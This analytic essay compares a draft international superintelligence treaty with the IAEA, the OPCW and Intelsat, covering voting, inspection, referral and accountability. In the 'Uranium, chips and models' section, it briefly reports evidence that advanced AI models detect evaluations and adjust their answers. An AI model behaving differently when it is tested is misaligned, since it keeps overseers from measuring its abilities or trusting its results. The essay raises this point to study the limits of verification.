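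The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not obviously an armed attack. Parties could agree not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but that agreement would not bind non-members. Scher and colleagues reply that governments which understood the danger would use force anyway, and that open rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. This is a reasonable argument for writing rules down, but it does not justify leaving the decision to use force to a single state.

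### What changed after September 2025

MIRI's draft from two months earlier, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same training limits but created a separate organisation, the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). It appeared on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters admitted that they were not well versed in international law, and they copied much of its structure from the chemical weapons organisation.

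| Question | September draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Do all members have a vote? | Yes, in a yearly conference | No |
| Who sits on the Council? | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Who can keep an emergency limit in force? | A majority of Council members present and voting | All Council members |
| Who approves a challenge inspection? | A majority of the Council | All Council members |
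| Who can remove the Director-General? | Two-thirds of the Council | All Council members |
| Who pays? | All parties | Council members |
| Who can amend the treaty? | All parties, with no vote against | All Council members |

The September draft also had a faster route for amendments. An amendment recommended by the Council took effect unless a party rejected it within 90 days. This is a form of tacit acceptance, in which a change binds states unless enough of them object by a deadline. Here one objection was enough, so every member could veto changes to the treaty itself.

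The technical staff had much more independence under the September draft. ISIA's own officials would have carried out challenge inspections. ISIA would have kept details of declared training runs to itself unless it found a breach. Developers could have started a mid-sized run after 30 days if ISIA had neither replied nor asked for more time. No single state could have vetoed ISIA's decisions. Six votes could have kept an emergency limit in force when ten of the fifteen Council members, the minimum for a meeting, were present.

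In November the staff became more like a shared service for the United States and China, which pay for it, receive all its information and can each veto its decisions. Removing the Director-General, however, takes both governments, so either could keep in office someone the other distrusted until the term ended. That person could do little beyond issuing temporary emergency orders, but those orders might still stop training around the world for a month.

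The notes to the September draft explain that a central agency requires more trust than a two-country arrangement would, and that states may doubt it can stay independent of its most powerful members. The November version makes it harder for the staff to expand their authority against American or Chinese wishes, but it also removes most of the other members' protection against an expansion that both governments want.

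### A pause ordered by national institutes

Both MIRI drafts ban large training runs in advance, whereas the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would allow them under supervision. It sets a compute threshold above which outside auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI systems, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

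A network of national institutes would be easier to start, because several governments already have such institutes. It would also spread control across several staffs, so no two governments would own the whole system. But each institute belongs to a government, and the government with the leading developers on its territory has the most reason to be lenient. Much would depend on whether foreign institutes could order a pause over that government's objection. None of the seven institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list is in China, so the network would at first have lacked one of the two countries that matter most.

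The larger difficulty is knowing when to pause. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can considerably alter a model's results, and the British institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scher and colleagues would not wait for such tests. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more invasive measures. The conditional treaty would burden society much less if the tests were reliable. With present tests, the network might order a pause too late or on evidence that a government could easily dispute.

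### Objections and replies

The objection to control by two states is strong. Scher and colleagues reply that the Council reflects the real distribution of power and can act faster with fewer members. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, the next competitor might need a couple of years. By these estimates, both countries must take part, but they also need everyone else. Scher and colleagues propose attracting other states with security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions if that fails. States that joined would accept future obligations on which they had no vote.

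The precedents are also weaker than they seem. Scher and colleagues cite American and Soviet missile treaties in which each side checked the other. Those treaties limited the arsenals of the two governments that controlled them, whereas the draft agreement would give two governments control over limits on everyone.

Many scientists would object more to the limits on research. The agreement restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. States may not support prohibited research, including by publishing or teaching it. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² FLOP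 to match a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a week's work for 16 unmonitored H100s. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, may have cut it by a factor of seven.

If the aim is a halt lasting decades, this reply is convincing, because a limit on computation alone would soon fail. The claim that the restrictions would stay narrow is less convincing. A cheaper way to train a medical model may also make general models cheaper, and officials would have to decide how to classify the research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the technical body could monitor their employment. This may be feasible, since the leading companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff. But Scher and colleagues accept that a few people working on an entirely different approach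 to AI might escape notice.

Such monitoring would also be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. They mention narrow powers and transparency as possible safeguards. Even if they are right that the present course is worse, the treaty would still need strong safeguards.

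### The missing checks

The draft protects members' secrets fairly carefully, though it does much less to protect members from the treaty body itself. Inspectors cannot take data away from training facilities, and no state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council raises the limit.

No outside court or arbitrator can rule on whether the technical body has exceeded its powers, which matters because its mandate can grow. The body is allowed to help redefine "dangerous AI activities" as the agreement operates, but "fundamental revisions" need an amendment, and nobody outside the Council can decide whether a particular change is fundamental. For example, Article VIII refers changes in the definition of restricted research to the procedure in Article III, but the list of articles covered by the ordinary part of that procedure omits Article VIII. A government could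 therefore argue that the staff may redefine restricted research only in an emergency, and the Council would settle the dispute.

A Council member under suspicion may also vote on its own case. A "consensus minus one" rule, like the one for country reviews under the Anti-Bribery Convention, would prevent this in a larger Council, but in a Council of two it would let the accuser decide alone. The other members cannot refuse the budget or dismiss the Director-General. A company has no right to appeal if an inspector rejects its training run, whereas one design that Maas and Villalobos describe includes an arbitration board for developers.

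The technical body does not have to publish its reasons when it changes a threshold, and details of its model tests stay confidential unless the Director-General thinks disclosure may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. The draft protects whistleblowers who report hidden chips or forbidden research, but it has no specific channel for reporting abuse by the technical body.

The agreement has no expiry date either. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might end the halt once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, has succeeded for several years and experts agree that its methods work. The articles do not include these conditions, so the restrictions would continue until the United States and China both agreed to lift them, even if every other member thought the danger had passed.

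## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspection, voting and referral

The draft agreement on superintelligence would let the United States and China each block a finding against itself. By contrast, in June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The plan failed, and the IAEA, founded eleven years later, has much weaker powers than Baruch proposed. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" sometimes seem to have his plan in mind.

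### The Baruch Plan

Baruch wanted an international authority to own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, and to license and inspect the rest. A government that seized one of the authority's plants or secretly built a bomb would be punished, even if it was a permanent member of the Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the system was working.

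The Soviet Union wanted these steps in the reverse order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union also expected to lose most votes at the UN, where the United States had many more allies. Without a veto, it would have had to accept whatever punishment those allies chose. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, so a different voting rule might not have changed its mind.

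On 30 December 1946, the commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Security Council had to act next, and the Soviet Union could use the veto there that Baruch wanted to restrict. A similar restriction for AI would face the same difficulty, since the United States and China both hold vetoes and are home to the leading developers.

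### The Board and its inspectors

The agency began work in 1957 with a more modest bargain. It would help countries use nuclear energy and check that they did not use the help to make weapons, while governments kept their own reactors and fuel. The checks became much broader under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Article III requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) explains. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty, which other members have long resented.

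Each party without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples for laboratory analysis, then compare what they find with the declaration. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and loses it if the inspectors cannot return.

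A 35-member Board of Governors oversees the IAEA's work. The outgoing Board picks 13 members, mainly for their advanced nuclear industries, and the General Conference, where every member state has a seat, elects the other 22. Each governor has one vote and none has a veto. The budget needs two-thirds of those present and voting, but most other decisions, including a finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, need only a simple majority. Abstentions do not count, so if 33 governors attend and 11 abstain, 12 votes are enough for a simple majority.

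Changing the Board is much harder. In 1999, members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but it has not entered into force because too few members have ratified it.

Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Statute uses "shall" for these steps, so the process is automatic in theory, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. In practice, the Board takes a political vote on whether there is a breach, and sometimes another on when to report it. The Board's own penalties are light. It can withdraw the agency's assistance, ask for equipment back and recommend that the General Conference suspend a state's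 membership rights. Sanctions have to come from the Security Council, where five states have a veto.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a safeguards agreement and regular inspections before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors checked the material it had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. The Board found Iraq in breach in July 1991, but its referral added little because the Council had already ordered Iraq to give up the programme.

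The agency now needed a way to find undeclared nuclear work in countries where inspections had not been imposed after a defeat in war. It did this partly by reading its existing agreements more broadly. In February 1992 the Board affirmed that the agency could ask for a special inspection at a place the state had not declared, because the standard agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. The secretariat similarly thought that inspectors needed no new permission to take environmental samples at sites they could already enter. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium.

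For other measures, the agency did seek new consent. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each state is free to sign or refuse. A state that joins must also report its uranium mines, some research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit many more places, often at a day's notice. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that this method is weak because the most worrying states can decline the most intrusive inspections.

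Modified Code 3.1, the rule on when states must send the agency the design of a new plant, falls between the two methods. States used to send the design 180 days before nuclear material arrived at the plant. In 1992 the Board asked for it as soon as a government decided to build, and governments accepted this by changing the technical arrangements attached to their agreements. Iran accepted in 2003. In 2007 it announced that it was suspending the rule, which its parliament had never ratified. The agency replied that neither side could drop the rule alone. In June 2025 the Board counted the suspension among Iran's failures, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

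This is a small-scale competence dispute, and the agency is in a strong position to win it. Under the standard safeguards agreement, most disagreements about the agreement's meaning go to arbitration. The exception is a Board finding that inspectors cannot verify that material has stayed out of weapons, so a state cannot take the Board to arbitration on the most serious question. The Board made that finding about Iran in the same resolution. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong, but the rating mainly reflects how well the agency can hold states to account. The agency itself is much less accountable to an outside tribunal.

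### North Korea leaves

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. Laboratory analysis of samples from the first inspections suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that probably held nuclear waste, using a power that the Board had affirmed a year earlier. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

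On 1 April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. The Council only called on it to cooperate, and the United States opened direct talks. North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors.

That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the NPT. Article X of the treaty requires 90 days' notice, but North Korea claimed that it had already served all but one of those days in 1993. On 12 February the Board again referred North Korea to the Security Council, by 31 votes to none with 2 abstentions. The Council took no action on the referral, and it imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. The inspectors had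 done their job well and almost all of the Board agreed with them, but this made very little difference.

### Iran from 2006 to November 2026

The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour. The Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, then imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran responded to the referral by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, so inspectors could see less as the pressure on Iran increased. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions.

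The present dispute began with uranium particles found at places Iran had not declared. On 12 June 2025, the Board decided that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 was a breach, but postponed its report to the Security Council. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, DW reported. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States later joined. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency.

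| Date | The Board's decision | For | Against | Abstained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | UN sanctions; Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol |
| 12 June 2025 | Find Iran in breach, report postponed | 19 | 3 | 11 | Israel attacked the next day; Iran suspended cooperation |
| 10 June 2026 | Demand an account of the uranium and access to it | 21 | 3 | 10 | Inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites |
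| 9 September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | The Council met on 27 October |

The Board also passed a resolution in November 2025 asking for information about the uranium. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran then cancelled an agreement with the agency on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites. A second war with Israel and the United States began in February 2026.

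Support for the Western resolutions rose from 19 votes to 23, but the inspectors' access did not improve. The board referred Iran to the Security Council in both 2006 and 2026, by a large majority each time, but in 2026 Russia and China voted against. Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* described the second referral as largely symbolic because either country could veto new sanctions.

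States had found one way around the veto. Under the 2015 deal's snapback rule, a party could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. A veto would block that vote, so it could only help the party that complained. This is perhaps the closest governments have come to what Baruch wanted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule, and the sanctions came back on 27 September 2025, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

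Russia and China say the snapback was illegal. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the expert panel meant to monitor the restored sanctions, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it. The panel had never started work because the Council had not approved its members, so the sanctions were restored automatically but the panel did not monitor them.

As of November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They could not verify 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to near weapons grade or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times). Iranian MPs debated leaving the NPT, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* reported (Euronews, 2026).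 On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026).

Iran argues that the agency's findings provide a pretext for military attacks. Its foreign minister complained that the strikes of June 2025 came within 24 hours of the Board's vote, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. An operation of that size must have taken a long time to prepare, so the vote probably did not cause it. For years before the bombing, Iran had also refused to explain the uranium particles. Still, a government that has seen bombs follow a finding has a reason to keep inspectors out, and an attacker can use its declarations to locate the sites.

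A register of AI data centres would have the same drawback. The drawback would be worse under the draft superintelligence agreement, which lets a single state attack without the Council's permission. Inspectors would also have to persuade their hosts that they were not spies. When the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had to assure Iran that his staff would try to protect confidential information, The Business Times reported.

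### Uranium, chips and models

Nuclear inspectors can estimate how many weapons a uranium stockpile could make from its weight and enrichment level. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the form that bombs need. The agency treats about 25 kg as enough for one weapon, so Iran's stockpile would be enough for about ten. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026) reports that the agency also estimates about ten, if Iran enriched the material further.

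Rost argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent. A test can show that a model can break into a network, but a model that fails the test may still be able to do so. Rost also cites evidence that advanced models can detect evaluations with up to 80% accuracy and adjust their answers. An inspector's presence does not change the weight of uranium, and the inspector can weigh it without knowing how to build a bomb. Judging a very capable model, however, may require abilities that the inspector lacks.

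One reply is to count the equipment instead. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose limits on training computation and a global registry to track advanced chips from factory to user. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, but the technical point does not depend on that aim. Inspectors can count chips in a declared building much as they count fuel rods, and can do so before anyone has trained a dangerous model. This restores much of the analogy with nuclear inspection for an agreement that limits large training runs.

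Counting chips solves only part of the problem, because the same number of chips can do more as algorithms improve, whereas 25 kg of uranium-235 will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in 2040 as it is today. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less computation than before. This seems sensible, but it would again require capability tests, as well as somebody with the power to change the limit quickly. The IAEA has never needed such a power, because the properties of uranium do not change, so its record offers little guidance on how to control one.

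Speed is an even bigger problem. After its finding against Iran, the Board took almost 15 months to make a referral. Scaling up the figures in the draft superintelligence agreement suggests that ten thousand H100 chips working together efficiently would reach the agreement's absolute limit on training in about 28 hours. The developer could then copy the finished model to another country over the internet, and inspectors would find nothing missing from the building. An AI agency would need the power to stop a training run before its board had met. The IAEA has never had such power over a reactor or an enrichment plant.

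## The chemical weapons organisation: a new power created by majority vote

When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the IAEA could not force it to admit inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a tougher inspection rule, but no state is known to have used it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, gained a new power in June 2018, when its members voted to let its staff name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The treaty does not expressly mention this task, and Russia still calls the vote illegal.

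### The organs and their votes

All 193 members of the OPCW sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which oversees the Executive Council and the Technical Secretariat. The Council has 41 members and handles business between the Conference's sessions, including suspected breaches. The Secretariat, in The Hague, employs the inspectors. The Conference appoints the Secretariat's head, the Director-General, on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once.

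The two political organs count votes on matters of substance differently. The Conference needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions do not count. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

### An inspection that only a large majority can stop

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The member sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and gives the suspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive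 or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in this vote.

Under the Council's ordinary rule, an inspection would need 28 votes, and 14 members could prevent it by abstaining. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote against it within 12 hours. Members who are undecided, absent or afraid of offending either side therefore help it go ahead. The draft superintelligence agreement copied the challenge inspection without this rule, so either the United States or China could block a visit alone.

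The host can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and can refuse to admit an observer from the accusing state, though the final report must record the refusal. The Council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

These protections may partly explain why states have held back. An accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and a guilty government can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The accused may also retaliate with a request of its own. The longer nobody uses the procedure, the more hostile the first request will seem. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to "establish a precedent".

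Syria offered an obvious opportunity to request a challenge inspection. The United States and its allies instead bombed three sites there on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection, and that their choice of one of the targets was questionable. If an AI treaty relied on governments to accuse each other, they might likewise fail to request inspections. Routine visits at short notice would be easier to carry out because no government would have to make an accusation first.

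### Naming the attackers in Syria

Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks. A fact-finding mission from the secretariat later investigated whether chemical weapons had been used, but its mandate did not include identifying who used them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and it blamed Islamic State for others. Russia vetoed a renewal in October 2017, and the team's mandate expired the next month. Western governments had themselves declined to support Russian proposals for a mechanism that would have covered more than Syria, according to SWP (2018), a German research institute.

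Britain moved the matter to the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. On 29 May 2018 Britain asked for a special session of the Conference, a request that needed the support of a third of the members. Britain had its own reason to act, since someone had used a nerve agent in Salisbury that March. According to Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), this was the first special session held at a member's request since 2002.

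Thirty other states sponsored the British draft. The Conference rejected five proposed amendments and adopted the text on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Burundi withdrew a rival draft after the result. Russia objected that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision. That figure is correct, but the convention does not count votes that way.

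Paragraph 10 of the OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) requires the secretariat to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria. It covers cases where the fact-finding mission has found that use was likely and cases on which the joint team had not reported. The secretariat must report regularly to the Council and the UN Secretary-General. Paragraph 19 endorses "universal attribution", meaning that investigators should identify those behind every chemical attack, wherever it happens. Paragraph 20 lets the Director-General lend experts to any member that asks for help investigating an attack on its own territory.

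### Was an amendment necessary?

Supporters of the decision rely mainly on Article VIII, which allows the Conference to decide any question related to the convention and requires it to review compliance and promote the convention's purpose. The secretariat must also perform functions that the Conference delegates to it. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* adds an annex clause requiring inspectors to report any information that "might serve to identify the origin of any chemical weapons used". Paragraph 10 of the decision uses almost the same words, evidently to make the new task look like an old one.

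Russia argued in its Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame, and that members could add one only by amending the convention under Article XV. Doing it any other way, Russia said, would impose commitments that states had not accepted when they signed. It also claimed that assigning blame is part of the power to coerce states, and that this power belongs to the Security Council alone. India voted against the new power for a different reason. The Synergia Foundation's *OPCW* reports that India's representative said the Director-General would gain "unprecedented and unchecked powers".

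Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, makes the fullest legal case that the decision exceeded the Conference's powers. He argues that the OPCW's inspections concern whether states possess chemical weapons, whereas attribution concerns what someone did in a particular conflict. He accepts that the Conference could arguably have set up its own inquiry, but argues that it could not give the job to the secretariat, which has a technical role and must bring unresolved doubts about compliance to the Council.

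The treaty's text does not support all of this. Article IX provides a separate procedure for inspections "in the case of alleged use", so the drafters expected inspectors to investigate attacks as well as stockpiles. Orakhelashvili quotes the clause on delegated functions but gives it little weight. The Conference can delegate only powers it has, but it could hardly review compliance with a ban on use without asking who broke the ban. The new investigators also report to the Executive Council, so they do not bypass it. As for the Security Council, even Orakhelashvili agrees that a mechanism for establishing responsibility is not in itself coercion.

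Other parts of the case against the decision are stronger. The annex covers information that inspectors come across while investigating an attack, and a team set up to find the culprit goes considerably further. Naming an armed group such as Islamic State is also not a review of any state's compliance. States that opposed the team still have to help pay for it, because they share the OPCW's costs, and a member that falls two years behind with its payments loses its vote. Russia and Iran tried to amend the first budget that included the team, but lost by a wide margin.

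On balance, the text supports an implied power to investigate attacks in a member state already suspected of using chemical weapons. It gives much less support to a power for the secretariat to investigate anywhere on its own initiative. No court has ruled on the question, so the Conference in effect judged its own authority. The size of the majority cannot settle the question either. Orakhelashvili cites the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, for the principle that following the correct voting procedure does not give a body a power it lacks.

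The choice of procedure also decided the outcome. A single vote against an amendment defeats it, so Russia was demanding a process in which it had a veto. That veto would have protected the states' original bargain, but it would also have let a close ally of the accused government prevent any investigation.

### What the investigators found

The secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team. In its first report, published in April 2020, the team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017. This was the secretariat's first formal accusation that a member had used chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

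In July the OPCW's Executive Council demanded that Syria stop all use of chemical weapons and cooperate fully with the secretariat. According to HSToday, it also complained that Syria had refused to give the team access, which it said a 2013 Security Council resolution required. The 2018 decision had let the secretariat investigate who had used chemical weapons, but the OPCW still relied on the Security Council's authority for access to Syrian territory.

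On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights, including its votes in the Conference and the Council. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. No member had received this penalty before. The suspension changed little while Bashar al-Assad remained in power. After his fall in 2024, the new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets there. The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision, and the Council adopted it by consensus, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* (2026).

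One of Orakhelashvili's objections was that naming Syria as the attacker meant assuming it had hidden weapons, which inspectors should have established first. The discovery confirmed that Syria did have hidden weapons. This does not make the decision lawful, but it shows that investigating attacks can expose a false declaration that ordinary inspections have missed.

The secretariat has not claimed a general power to assign blame. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told members in November 2025 that paragraph 19 stated only a principle. In OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), he said that a worldwide authority had been "out of the question" in 2018 and that members must decide on any other country case by case. A month earlier, Russia's envoy had accused the OPCW of overstepping its mandate with a new office for investigations that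 assign blame, according to TASS's *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization’s credibility*.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

The special session of 2002 concerned the Director-General, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat who had taken office in 1997. In 2000 the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. He refused. A motion of no confidence failed in the Council in March, so the United States called the special session, at which the Conference dismissed him on 22 April with immediate effect. Bustani alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

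He took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff complaints against many international bodies. The OPCW replied that its head was not a staff member and that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that ending an official's appointment early was an administrative act, even when the organisation's highest body did it for political reasons.

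The ILO Administrative Tribunal set Bustani's dismissal aside. It found the stated reason, "lack of confidence", extremely vague. It held that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure, and that this protection would be lost if members could end the term at will. Dismissal for grave misconduct might be lawful, but only after the official had been able to present a defence before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had no such hearing. The Tribunal awarded him his lost salary, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs.

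Bustani had not asked for his job back, so he stayed out of office, as the United States wanted. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so its members shared the cost. The judgment may make another dismissal of this kind less likely, but a government that badly wants to remove an agency head could consider such damages small enough to accept. An AI agency would be especially vulnerable to this pressure if the countries with the leading developers also paid most of its budget. Its head might hesitate to order an American company to pause if the United States could then force a vote on the head's job.

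The tribunal could intervene only because Bustani had an employment contract. Russia had no equivalent court in which to challenge the 2018 decision, although that decision affected far more people and states.

| Date | Organ | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Council | Ask Bustani to resign | 17 | 5 | 18 | 28 |
| April 2002 | Conference | Dismiss Bustani | 48 | 7 | 43 | 37 |
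| June 2018 | Conference | Identify attackers in Syria | 82 | 24 | 26 | 71 |
| July 2020 | Council | Demand that Syria comply | 29 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| April 2021 | Conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 |

The last column applies each organ's rule for matters of substance. If abstentions had counted towards the total in the Conference, its three decisions would have needed 66, 88 and 91 votes, and all would have failed. A treaty could require two-thirds of all members for any decision that adds a power or removes the agency's head. This rule would have kept Bustani in office, but it would also have prevented the organisation from identifying who carried out the attacks on Ltamenah.

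### A former Director-General on AI

Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW during the 2018 vote, campaigned for the new power. He called the lack of attribution a "major gap" and said in London that there might be good reasons to clarify the organisation's role, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. Bustani's case is a reason to protect agency heads from their members, but a well-protected head can also press for a wider mandate. Üzümcü did so openly, and the members made the final decision.

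In September 2026, Üzümcü and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, published an article on AI in *Time*. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

The founders of an AI body modelled on the OPCW will have to decide whether its staff may assign blame. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, other governments would want to know which company or state was responsible, and the accused government would ask who had authorised the staff to say so. The evidence could be harder to interpret than traces of sarin, since many people may be running copies of the same model. It would be better to settle the staff's authority in the founding treaty than after an attack, when states already know whom the investigators are likely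 to name.

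## Intelsat: votes in proportion to use

The chemical weapons organisation gives each member one vote in its Conference, however much that member pays. From 1964, Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, instead gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs, which depended on how much it was likely to use the network. The United States started with 61% of the votes and in 1971 agreed to a cap of 40%.

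### An American majority

President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. The Americans were behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They also wanted influence in developing countries, but the telephone company AT&T was planning its own network, which would mostly have served rich ones. To prevent an AT&T monopoly, Congress in 1962 created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company whose fifteen directors included three presidential appointees.

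The US government kept the negotiations away from the UN, where it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The parties signed an interim agreement in August 1964, only two years after Congress had acted.

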